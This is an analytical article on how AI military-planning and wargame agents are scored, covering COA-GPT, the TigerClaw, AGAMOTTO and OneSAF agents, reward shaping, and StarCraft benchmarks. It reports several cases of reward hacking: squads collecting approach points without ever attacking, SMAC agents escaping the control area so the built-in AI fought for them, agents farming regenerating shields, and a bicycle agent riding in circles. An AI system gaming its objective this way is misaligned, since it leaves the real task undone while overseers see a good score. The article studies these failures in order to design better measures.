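In the first-year report, Narayanan and colleagues planned to go beyond casualties by deriving further rewards from the commander's intent, so that units would stay together as teams, attack the intended objective together and behave in a way that a military expert would find reasonable. A simulator can measure the first two from the units' positions, but the third needs an expert, and none of the published TigerClaw results from 2021 includes an officer's rating of the agent's behavior.

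## COA-GPT: a higher score with more friendly losses

Three years after the first TigerClaw results, Goecks and Waytowich tried a different kind of planner on the same map. COA-GPT uses a large language model, a program that learns from text to produce text, to write courses of action (COAs), the candidate plans a commander chooses from. It is not a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, because it does not train on simulated battles or collect a reward. The study compared its plans with four RL agents and a human expert on three measures, which ranked them differently. COA-GPT scored more points than the RL agents but lost more friendly units, and it destroyed about as many enemy units.

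### One order for each unit

The experiments used two OpenAI models from late 2023. GPT-4 Turbo received only text, while GPT-4 with vision also received a satellite image with both forces drawn on it. The prompt sets the mission, which is to cross the river, destroy the enemy and seize Lion. It gives the positions of four bridges and all 33 units, so the model plans without fog of war. It also includes a few sentences of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and on offensive and defensive tasks.

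As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, COA-GPT's prompt contains no scoring formula, but the RL agents trained on the same score later used to rank them. A good score is therefore more impressive for COA-GPT than for an agent that trained for 112,000 battles to raise it.

The model outputs a name for the plan, a summary of the strategy and one command for each of the 16 friendly units. Each command sends a unit either to a point on the map, fighting any enemy it meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. There is no command to wait, hold a position or withdraw, and each unit follows its order until the battle ends.

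### The reinforcement learning baselines

Goecks and Waytowich took their RL results from the 2022 study by Waytowich and colleagues, who trained four agents, each with a different set-up. Two agents learned with a curriculum and two without. In each pair, one agent received an image of the whole battlefield, including the terrain, and the other received a list of 287 numbers, such as unit positions and health, that left out the terrain.

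In the recorded battle used for the curriculum, a human avoided the Red units near the bridge and fought them in a corner of the map. At first, the agent took over after about 95 per cent of the recording, on average. Once it had finished at least 50 battles with a score similar to the human's, it took over 20 per cent of the recording earlier. Waytowich and colleagues call this rule naive because an agent that never reaches the threshold keeps starting from the same point.

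The table shows the average losses of the four agents and the points that follow from them at 10 points per unit.

| RL agent | Friendly units lost | Enemy units lost | Points from kills and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Curriculum, numbers | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24 |
| No curriculum, image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |
| No curriculum, numbers | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11 |

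The agent that lost the most friendly units also destroyed the most enemy units, so which agent was best depends on the measure. Waytowich and colleagues attribute the higher rewards of the image-based agents to fewer friendly losses. That explanation fits the two agents trained with a curriculum but not the two trained without one, where the image-based agent lost 2.35 more friendly units than its counterpart and still earned a higher reward.

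Only the first agent in the table kept most of its units alive. The other three lost between 67 and 85 per cent of theirs, so "better than the RL baselines" could mean very different things depending on the baseline.

### Where the extra points came from

Even without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher mean reward than any of the four RL agents. The version with the picture performed about as well as the earlier methods. Both improved after feedback, and the best variant scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert.

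Every COA-GPT variant, with or without feedback, had higher friendly losses than the baselines. Goecks and Waytowich present the average losses in bar charts and do not discuss their size. If this comparison covers all four RL agents, COA-GPT lost more than 13.57 of its 16 units per battle on average. If it refers mainly to the best curriculum agent, the losses could be much lower.

The score formula, which gives crossings, retreats, kills and losses the same weight of 10 points, shows where the additional points must have come from. If net crossings are crossings minus retreats, the difference between two planners is:

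Extra net crossings = extra score ÷ 10 + extra friendly losses − extra enemy losses

COA-GPT had a higher score, more friendly losses and about the same enemy losses. It must therefore have had enough additional net crossings to more than offset its additional losses. The next table shows how many more it would need to match the best curriculum agent's score, assuming that both destroyed 13.17 Red units. The table's loss figures for COA-GPT are hypothetical.

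| Friendly units lost by COA-GPT | Extra net crossings needed for an equal score |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.1 |
| 14 | 11.1 |

With 16 units, net crossings cannot exceed 16. If COA-GPT did lose 14 units, the curriculum agent can have averaged no more than about five net crossings. This is possible because that agent learned from a human who avoided the enemy near the bridge, and the formula does not require a force that is winning by fire to cross.

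Crossing the river is part of the stated mission, so COA-GPT did improve on something that mattered. But a unit that crosses and is then destroyed scores the same as one that stays behind. A force that reaches the east bank and is destroyed there can therefore score as high as one that holds it, if it makes up for its losses with extra crossings or kills.

The ranking may also depend heavily on the weight given to a friendly loss. Suppose COA-GPT led the curriculum agent by 20 points and lost seven more units. Raising the deduction from 10 to 13 points per unit would lower COA-GPT's score by 21 points more than the curriculum agent's and reverse the order. No military principle makes 10 the right number. An agent trained with a deduction of 13 might have learned to fight differently, so recalculating old results gives only a rough idea of the effect.

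Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses were higher because COA-GPT gives a single order at the start, whereas the baselines can react throughout the battle. This is plausible, since a damaged unit under COA-GPT keeps advancing. The limited commands may also be a cause, because a planner that can only send units forward or at a target will tend to produce both crossings and casualties. Letting the model revise its plan during the battle, or adding an order to hold back, could have distinguished between the two explanations. The paper presents updating plans during a mission as a strength of the system, but the reported battles did not use it.

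In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, compares COA-GPT's count of enemy losses with the body counts that American commanders reported in Vietnam, and warns that the count could favour attrition over a manoeuvre that avoids unnecessary fighting. The comparison fits only in part. Units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties to please their superiors, which a simulator's automatic count rules out. Enemy losses also hardly affected the ranking here, because they were nearly equal across the planners. Gallitelli's complaint that every loss has the same value is more relevant. The formula deducts 10 points for the loss of either a scout unit or a tank unit, whatever the unit was doing when Red destroyed it.

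### Two rounds of fixed feedback

COA-GPT lets a commander comment on a plan in ordinary language and then revises the plan. To treat all plans equally, the researchers gave the same two comments every time. The first was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The second told the model to send only the scout to Bridge Bobcat, the northern crossing, and to split the other ground units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit.

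These comments determine most of the plan. Blue has two aviation units, one scout and 13 other ground units. After the second round, a person has chosen tasks for all 16, and the model mainly assigns ground units to groups and writes the commands. The final variants are therefore closer to a human plan coded by a language model than to the model's own plan. The text-only version's lead over the RL agents before any feedback is better evidence of the model's own ability.

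The second comment also fits the pattern of more crossings and more losses. The coordinates given for Bridge Bobcat mark its exit, so the scout has to cross the bridge to reach them. The enemy artillery is presumably on the east bank with the rest of Red's defence, so the 13 other ground units have to cross as well. If all 14 cross, they earn 140 points before destroying anything.

One of those 13 is the mortar unit, which can normally support an attack from behind the tanks. The mortars finished with 100 per cent of their health under the best curriculum agent, but under the second comment they advance on enemy artillery with the other units.

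Goecks and Waytowich report that scores varied less after feedback and regard this as an advantage. A commander may well want predictable results, but the identical comments used in this experiment would have made the plans more alike whatever the model's abilities, and similar plans produce similar scores. Comments from several officers, each responding to the plan in front of them, would have been a harder test.

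### Fifty battles from five plans

For each variant, the language model wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. They report the mean and standard deviation over all 50 battles. But the game is nearly deterministic, so the same orders against the same scripted enemy lead to almost the same battle, and repeat runs of a plan add very little information.

A standard formula estimates how many independent battles the 50 are worth. If *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of runs that use the same plan, then:

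Effective number of battles = 50 ÷ (1 + 9*ρ*)

The result is 50 with no correlation, 5.5 at a correlation of 0.9, and 5 (the number of plans) when the runs are identical.

This greatly affects the uncertainty. Suppose the scores of different plans have a standard deviation of 40 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 11 points on either side of the mean with fifty independent battles, but about 50 points with five independent plans. A lead of 30 points over an RL agent would look convincing with fifty battles but could easily be chance with five plans.

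The comparison with the human is even closer. If each unit can earn points for at most one net crossing, the highest possible score is 10 × (16 + 17) = 330 points, so the gap of 3.4 per cent is at most about 11 points, or roughly what one unit earns by crossing. Unless the five plans scored almost identically, they are too few to show whether the best variant was slightly worse than the human, equal or slightly better. Choosing the best of six variants after seeing the results also tends to overstate its performance.

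The human played 15 trials and had finer control over the units than COA-GPT did. A player who can redirect a damaged unit or exploit an opening should do better than one who gives a single set of orders. Someone who fights nearly the same battle 15 times can also learn how Red will react. COA-GPT came close to the human's score despite these disadvantages, although by then it had received two pieces of human advice. The 15 trials are good evidence of how this one expert played the scenario, but much weaker evidence about experts in general.

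The RL results have a similar limitation. Waytowich and colleagues tested each trained agent in 100 battles, which measures that agent fairly precisely. But with only one agent per set-up, the results don't show how much training runs differ, and another run with the same method might have produced a much better or worse agent. A fairer comparison of the methods would use many plans from the language model and several separately trained RL agents.

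### Alignment with the commander's intent

Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT was better than the other methods at developing plans aligned with the commander's intent. None of their three measures directly tests that alignment, and the score has no term for Lion. Gallitelli says the score rewards seizing key terrain, but the only terrain in the formula is the bridges.

In the paper's examples, friendly units start at around 12 on the map's west–east axis, the bridges end at around 80, and Lion is at 200. A unit therefore earns its points for crossing after about 36 per cent of the eastward journey, and it earns nothing more for movement, even if it goes on to take the objective.

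The paper's other evidence is a set of pictures showing how the plan changes after each comment. The aviation units turn towards the enemy aircraft, and later the ground force splits towards the artillery. This shows that the model can follow written instructions, which is useful and which the RL agents could not do. But the comments are orders about which unit should go where, and intent matters most when orders no longer fit the situation. COA-GPT's units kept their first orders whatever happened, so the battles never tested whether the model understood the purpose of the operation.

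The prompt does require something closer to a military assessment, since each plan must include an explanation of why it is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the alternatives. "Acceptable" means that the plan balances what it sacrifices and risks against the advantage gained, which is the issue the higher losses raise. The language model wrote the explanations, and no commander rated them or the outcomes. Officers could have graded the plans without knowing who had written them, as they did in the earlier CADET programme.

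Armies already use briefings to check whether subordinates have understood an order. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Goecks and Waytowich, describes two kinds. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the higher commander's intent, and explain how their own plan serves it. In a back briefing, they go through routes, formations, risks and coordination in more detail. The commander can correct a misunderstanding before anyone moves. Applied to COA-GPT, a confirmation briefing could reveal whether Lion is the plan's objective or only a name in the prompt, and a commander could ask why the mortars are advancing with the tanks. The paper discusses future command systems in general and reports no new test of COA-GPT.

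### Later planning systems and soldier trials

More recent work on language-model planning has begun to report mission success and cost separately. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner in which several language-model agents divide the work of finding routes, analysing the situation, writing the plan and checking it. It improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and reduced average operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with a language model that plans in a single step. Because the two figures are separate, readers can see that operational cost did not rise with mission success. They could not make the same check from COA-GPT's total reward without the accompanying loss charts.

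The Army now uses COA-GPT in experiments with soldiers. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the system was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders can now direct it by drawing on a shared map as well as by writing to it. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, calls communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team a major scientific hurdle, which is more cautious than the 2024 paper's conclusion. The laboratory plans to refine the system using soldiers' feedback, but its announcement includes no battle scores, losses or ratings of plans from the exercise.

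## AGAMOTTO and OneSAF: agents that avoid losses by not fighting

COA-GPT scored well while losing many of its units. In *AGAMOTTO*, a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute, the agents with the highest rewards took no casualties but also killed no one, although their task was to destroy an enemy squad. An older agent in OneSAF, an Army combat simulator, learned to reach its destination with little damage but rarely fired.

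### A squad attack in Razish

Matthew Corbett, who published the prototype's first results in 2026, designed it for leaders of companies and smaller units. They write their own plans, often in a few hours and with little help. A leader enters the plan in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that US forces use widely. The software copies the situation into a simulator called RIDE, where it can replay the leader's route or train an RL agent to find a better plan. Corbett allowed six hours for training, on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000.

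The test is set in Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California. Two squads of about ten soldiers face each other with small arms and no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. Soldiers cannot take cover in buildings. The friendly squad's task is an "attack to destroy", which means making the enemy force ineffective, usually by reducing its numbers. Enemy losses are therefore a more direct measure of success than in TigerClaw, where Blue also had to seize ground.

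The agent receives only its own position and its objective's. It does not observe how many soldiers are still alive or how much time is left. It earns and loses points as follows.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (battle ends in success) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (battle ends in failure) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
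| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes the squad farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time limit of 5,000 steps reached | 0 |

Destroying a squad of ten earns 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5 points, and losing one subtracts 5 + 10 × 0.50 = 10. Corbett also mentions a small deduction at every step to encourage speed, but the published list of rewards does not include it.

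### High rewards and no kills

Corbett trained the agents with soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm that encourages an agent to keep varying its actions. In the baseline condition, the agent also received a curiosity bonus for reaching situations it could not yet predict. The other four conditions each changed one setting. The mean rewards below cover the second half of the training battles.

| Condition | Mean reward | Enemy kills per battle | Friendly losses per battle | Training time (minutes) |
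|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 229 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 155 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 209 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 212 |
| No points for individual casualties | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 211 |

All five runs finished within six hours, and their rewards levelled off, which normally means that an agent has finished learning. A researcher who looked only at total reward would choose the agent with the shorter horizon, whose squad never harmed the enemy. The only agent that killed anyone had the second-lowest reward. The failure was visible in enemy losses but not in total reward. It would not have been visible in friendly losses alone either, because the three agents with the highest rewards had no friendly losses.

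A "kill" in these results could mean one soldier or a whole squad, because Corbett rewards both and does not define the unit. With the lower learning rate, the loss of 1.00 is probably one soldier, provided that the casualty figures and the rewards cover the same battles. Losing a squad of ten in every battle would have taken away 10 points, the most that a squad could earn by approaching, so the mean reward could not have reached its actual value of 1.77 or even exceeded zero.

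If kills use the same unit, the agent without casualty points killed about one enemy soldier in ten and lost an average of half a soldier per battle. That reading fits Corbett's conclusion that no condition achieved a successful ratio of kills to survivors, whereas destroying the entire enemy squad in every battle while losing half a soldier would have been an outstanding result.

All ten casualty figures are whole or half numbers, so they may come from very few battles. Corbett reports only one result per condition, and another run with the same settings might have turned out differently. The single kill is therefore weak evidence that removing the casualty points made the agent fight. The absence of kills in the other four conditions is stronger evidence that something in the setup discouraged fighting or made it hard to learn.

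### Earning points by approaching

The reward for moving closer can explain the high totals, though this is an inference from the published rewards and Corbett does not give the calculation. If the agent makes one decision per simulation step, a squad that moved closer at each of 5,000 steps would earn 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points. Destroying the enemy squad earns 9.5 points and ends the battle, so the squad can earn nothing more by approaching.

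The score of the agent without the curiosity bonus supports the assumption. That agent killed nobody, so its 8.20 points must have come from moving closer, which takes at least 8.20 ÷ 0.002 = 4,100 decisions. If it had decided only every second step, it would have made 2,500 decisions and could have earned at most 5 points.

A squad might move closer more than 4,000 times without arriving because it had a long way to go and each step covers only a fraction of a metre. But the squads in two other conditions suffered casualties, so contact with the enemy was possible within the time limit.

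The squad may instead have moved back and forth, earning 0.002 − 0.0008 = 0.0012 points for each step towards the enemy followed by a step away. Over 5,000 steps, this adds up to 3 points, too little to explain the baseline's 7.75. However, the points appear not to depend on how far the squad moves, so five short steps forward and one long step back would earn 5 × 0.002 − 0.0008 = 0.0092 points. Repeating this for the whole battle would earn about 7.7. If all steps have the same length, moving almost sideways has a similar effect, because each step brings the squad only slightly closer. Corbett does not report the squads' final distances from the enemy or their routes, which would show whether they did this.

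The TigerClaw agents in OpSim had the opposite incentive, since they lost points for every step they spent far from their goal.

### Why the agents did not attack

Attacking was also risky. Suppose every battle ends with one squad destroyed and the other unharmed, so the friendly squad gains 9.5 points or loses 10. A squad that can collect 7.75 points by staying away would need to win at least 91 per cent of its battles to earn more by attacking at once. It could earn over 19 points by approaching for nearly 5,000 steps and destroying the enemy at the end, but the agent does not observe the time, so it cannot learn when to attack.

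These totals overstate the appeal of staying away, because the agent trained on discounted rewards with γ = 0.99. With that factor, approaching forever is worth only 0.002 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.2 points, so a squad close to the enemy should attack if it expects to win more than about 52 per cent of the time. But even a certain victory 380 steps away is worth 9.5 × 0.99³⁸⁰, or about 0.2 points, the same as approaching forever.

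Corbett's explanation is that the agents converged too early on a local optimum, a behaviour that small changes cannot improve even though a very different one would be better. A leader planning by hand might find that better behaviour. The discounted figures make Corbett's explanation plausible. An agent has to win some battles before it can learn that attacking is worthwhile, and an untrained squad that wanders into enemy fire will mostly lose soldiers. Each death immediately takes away as many points as the agent earns from 250 steps of approaching. The agent may therefore learn to keep its distance long before it learns to fight.

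The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the agents failed to explore, more training or a good example might help. If the reward favours staying away, a better learning algorithm would only make them stay away more reliably.

### Shaping without profitable loops

Researchers have known about this kind of problem since at least 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

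A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that rewards based on a potential function avoid this problem. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof rests on what happens when these rewards add up. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, their sum is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

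The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, and the same happens over any number of steps. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends the battle, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the squad started. Every policy receives the same extra amount, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can make an inferior policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

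In Razish, the potential could fall by 0.002 points for every metre between the squads. Without discounting, a squad that starts 500 metres away would earn 1 point for closing the whole distance, however many steps it took. One long step back would cancel several short steps forward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the difference on small grid mazes, where the agent had to find an opening in a wall or a line of lava. In one version, the agent earned points for getting closer to the goal and lost none for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task, and almost all their test runs ended in loops. Over a full episode, the looping agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 points in bonuses, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1 point. With the same distance signal in potential-based form, agents reached the goal in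 97 per cent of tests in the wall maze and 61 per cent in the lava maze.

The theorem concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that an agent will find it. In the lava maze, the potential-based reward for straight-line distance did not speed up learning, because the straight line often led into the lava instead of through the opening. It also raised deaths early in training from 22.5 to 53.3 per cent of episodes. The potential was negative everywhere except in states that ended the episode, so stepping into the lava raised it to zero and earned an immediate bonus. Over a whole episode, this bonus did not favour death over reaching the goal, but an inexperienced agent reacts to immediate rewards. A combat agent could face the same problem, since losing its squad also ends the episode.

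Potential-based shaping would also leave the other rewards in Razish unchanged, and these may discourage an attack on their own. Suppose each squad has an even chance of winning and the winner loses five soldiers. A friendly victory scores 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 points and a defeat scores 2.25 − 10 = −7.75, so the average is about −0.4 points. Staying away until the time limit scores zero. A designer who wants the squad to attack even at equal strength would have to deduct points for reaching the time limit with the mission unfinished. The discount factor would also need to change, because with γ = 0.99 a deduction of 5 points 1,000 steps later counts for only 0.0002 points now.

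### The Generals.io agent

Shaping can also make an agent less aggressive, as it did in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand territory, build armies and try to capture the opponent's base. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent that first imitated strong human players and then played against earlier versions of itself. With only the basic reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent quickly turned to gathering troops and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off.

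The researchers then added potential-based shaping with this potential:

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's holdings to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is zero when the two sides are equal, and a two-to-one advantage and a two-to-one disadvantage have equal and opposite values. Castles have the largest weight because they produce new troops. The agent gains points from a favourable exchange of troops but loses them if the opponent restores the balance.

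With shaping, the agent took fewer unnecessary risks and built up a material advantage. It won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the agent trained without shaping. Win rate is a fair test of the change because winning is the purpose of the game, and it does not count land or troops. After further training against a group of earlier versions of itself, the agent ranked in the top 0.003 per cent of human players in one-on-one games.

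Shaping changed the agent's behaviour considerably, although by the theorem it leaves the best policy unchanged. This is possible because neither agent had reached the best policy. Good intermediate rewards helped the second agent get closer to it with the same kind of training.

### Imitating the leader's own plan

Corbett proposes a different remedy for AGAMOTTO, in which the agent learns from the plan the leader has already written. That plan is probably better than the random movements of an untrained agent.

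One method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second neural network to distinguish the leader's actions from the agent's. The agent earns a reward whenever this network classifies the agent's actions as the leader's. This removes the incentive to collect points for approaching, because GAIL does not use the mission rewards in the same way. But an agent that imitates the leader perfectly only reproduces the plan the leader already has.

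Corbett therefore prefers advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), which combines the example with the mission rewards. When AWAC updates the policy, it gives each recorded action this weight:

Weight = exp(A ÷ λ)

*A* is the action's estimated advantage over the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The constant λ controls how strongly the advantage affects the action's weight. If λ = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 has about 2.7 times the weight of one with an advantage of 0. The agent can therefore start from the leader's plan and move away from it where other actions earn more reward.

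This may solve the exploration problem, because the example leads the squad to the enemy, but it does not correct the rewards. If staying away earns more points than the leader's attack, AWAC will gradually favour staying away. Imitation learning also usually relies on many examples, and the leader provides only one. A route on a map may also not show the squad how to fight when it arrives.

Corbett has not yet tested either method. Planned evaluations are to measure casualties and mission completion in the simulator, and the time and mental effort of planning in a study with leaders. Reporting mission completion alongside casualties would make it easy to spot a squad that never attacks.

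### The OneSAF agent that rarely fired

OneSAF (One Semi-Automated Forces) controls its simulated soldiers and vehicles with human-written rules. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF* (Kelly, Pevey and Roach, 2022) describes an RL agent that researchers from the software company Quansight connected to OneSAF. Eric Kelly presented the work at a two-day workshop co-sponsored by the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) on 20 and 21 September 2022. SERC's event page, *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2022* (2022), lists the talk for the second day, but its *AI4SE 2022 Report* (2025) puts it on the first.

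The agent controls one Blue unit, which starts at a random place outside a town. Its goal is to kill a Red enemy that patrols the streets and to occupy the town. The reward has five parts: time or speed, distance to the destination, Blue's health, Red's health, and a penalty for leaving the area. The presentation does not give their weights.

Kelly and colleagues showed four recordings of the agent:

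- **In a different scenario**, Blue avoided the road to hide from Red, reached its destination efficiently and did not engage.
- **In the town**, Blue moved between the buildings and avoided damage, but did not fire even when conditions were right.
- **From high ground**, Blue located Red and then fired from a safe distance. The researchers thought it might be taking advantage of Red's poor accuracy at long range.
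- **Behind the buildings**, Blue moved along the tree line, waited for Red to stop patrolling and then fired, later than it should have.

The researchers gave the agent four stars for movement and one for firing, and the rule-based units in OneSAF still fired better. They attribute the difference between the agent's two ratings to the feedback it received during training. The agent learns at every step whether it has moved closer to its destination. A shot takes effect only after a chain of commands, and Blue met Red too rarely to get much practice. Corbett gives a similar explanation for AGAMOTTO, where the agents also received frequent points for movement and rarely experienced a successful fight.

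The presentation includes no counts of kills or losses, so the recordings cannot show how often the agent behaved in each way. A casualty table might list no Blue losses for both the second and fourth recordings, but it would not show, as the recordings do, that Blue was waiting for a better moment to fire only in the fourth.

Kelly and colleagues also gave the agent four stars for novel solutions, partly because it had learned to achieve its goal even though it could hardly fire. That is fair for the goal of reaching the town, but the stated goal also included killing the enemy, which Blue did not attempt in the second recording.

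The Army continues to invest in OneSAF. Halldale's *$127M Deal Advances US Army Simulation Program* (2025) reports a six-year contract to lead its development. Corbett names OneSAF as a simulator that AGAMOTTO could eventually use.

### When avoiding combat is good tactics

Armies often want a unit to avoid a fight. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), a doctrine manual that the Army has since replaced, advises commanders to minimize the resources they use on secondary efforts, as part of the principle of economy of force. A small unit that keeps the enemy occupied using few resources lets the commander concentrate strength where it matters most.

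The first OneSAF recording could show good tactics by this standard. If Blue's task was to reach an observation post or deliver a message, avoiding the road was sensible and a firefight would have put the task at risk.

Firing from a distance can also be correct. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-90-1* (2013), an older tactics manual, defines "attack by fire" as engaging an enemy without closing with it, to destroy, suppress, fix or deceive it. The agent in the third recording did something similar. But according to the manual, commanders normally assign this task when the mission does not require them to occupy ground. Blue was supposed to occupy the town, so the agent's tactic suited only half of the mission.

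Economy of force is a poor reason for the squads in Razish to avoid fighting, because their whole task was to destroy the enemy squad and the simulation contains no other friendly unit that could use the strength they saved. A real squad leader might still hesitate to attack an equal force in a village without support, and an officer reviewing the plan might agree. But that leader would report the problem, ask for artillery or reinforcements, or propose a different approach. The simulated squad could do none of these things, and it collected points while the enemy remained at full strength.

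A result of no kills and no friendly losses can therefore come from a successful reconnaissance patrol or a failed attack. If the Razish squads' orders had been to watch the enemy without being seen, the same casualty figures would have been consistent with success, although a commander would still have needed to know what the squads had observed.

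## StarCraft benchmarks that measure damage, survival and distance

Academic researchers also train teams of agents to fight simulated battles, mostly to compare learning algorithms. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common score. For years that score was usually the win rate. Newer benchmarks add damage, survival, distance to a target and many other measures, because designers kept finding agents that scored well for the wrong reasons.

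### Agents that left the battle to the game

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) consists of 14 small battles in *StarCraft II*. Each friendly unit has its own agent, which sees only a circle around that unit. The game's built-in AI, a set of hand-written rules, commands the enemy. A battle ends when one side has no units left or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Researchers can train agents with a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or with a shaped reward for damage, kills and victory.

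*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers, including one from Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the SMAC paper. In the first experiments without reward shaping, rewards went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the units had run out of the area in which the agents could control them. The simulator then handed the units back to the built-in AI, which was fairly competent and fought the battle. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

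Enemy losses alone could not have revealed this, because the count includes every enemy unit killed, no matter who commanded the units that killed it. As the agents got better at leaving the area, the built-in AI fought more of the battles, so enemy losses should have risen just as they do when agents learn to fight. Friendly losses and win rate have the same weakness. Counting the agents' attack orders would have exposed the problem, because those orders would have stayed rare while kills rose.

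A baseline in which the built-in AI commands both sides might also have raised suspicion. *SMACv2* (2022), which revises the benchmark, describes some of the original battles as symmetric, with the same units on both sides. In those battles, each side should win roughly half the time under this baseline. A team whose win rate levels off near one half may have learned only to hand control to the built-in AI.

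Mikayel Samvelyan describes another exploit in the same collection. Some enemy units have shields that regenerate, and the agents earned points for damaging shields as well as health. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then destroy them again. Suppose a unit has 100 health and 50 shield, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing the unit earns 150 points, while stripping its shield ten times earns 500 and leaves it alive. Enemy losses are a better measure than damage here, because damage would be high and kills low.

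Win rate has also lost much of its value for comparing algorithms. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that many algorithms now win nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios, and points out that teams with equal win rates may fight quite differently. One may concentrate its fire on a single enemy, while another retreats and shoots as the enemy follows. *RTSGameBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, adds six measures to win rate because win rate barely separates players when it is close to zero or one.

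### Twelve stratagems and five measures

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns 12 of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a Chinese collection of proverbs about cunning tactics, into *StarCraft II* scenarios in which a direct attack will probably fail. Victory often depends on destroying a particular building or surviving for a set time. The researchers calculate up to five measures for each scenario from recordings of the battles. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of battles and *M* is the number of friendly combat units.

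**Target proximity** records how often units come close to a critical target, such as the enemy's main building:

Target proximity = (1 ÷ NM) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(dᵢⱼ ≤ L)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance of unit *j* from the target in battle *i*, and *L* is a threshold, usually 6 map units. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As written, the formula cannot give a value above 1, but the published values reach the hundreds, so the researchers evidently count every moment a unit spends within range. A team that stays near the target therefore scores higher than one that destroys it quickly.

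**Directional alignment** compares each unit's movement from start to finish (v) with the straight line from its starting point to the target (t):

Directional alignment = (1 ÷ NM) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢⱼ · tᵢⱼ) ÷ |tᵢⱼ|²

A unit that ends on the target scores 1, and one that ends where it started scores 0. The formula ignores sideways distance. In one scenario, three algorithms scored 0.98 although none of their units came within 6 map units of the target.

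**Critical target damage** adds up the damage to each type of target (Dᵢⱼ) as a share of its full health:

Critical target damage = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (Dᵢⱼ ÷ Dmax,ⱼ)

**Ability use** counts how often units use special abilities, such as burrowing, where Aᵢₖ is the number of uses of ability *k* in battle *i*:

Ability use = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ Σₖ Aᵢₖ

**Unit survival** is the share of friendly units still alive at the end, so it is a casualty count in another form:

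Unit survival = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ (units remainingᵢ ÷ initial unitsᵢ)

Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning algorithms on 12 scenarios. Of the 252 combinations of algorithm and scenario, 198 had a win rate of zero. No algorithm won a battle in four of the scenarios, although a human player won all 12.

The added measures only partly explained win rates. Hong and colleagues found that a measure accounted for at least 60 per cent of the variation in win rate in 44.4 per cent of the combinations of measure and scenario they could analyse. They excluded cases with a win rate of zero, so this result cannot show how well the measures work in scenarios that no algorithm won.

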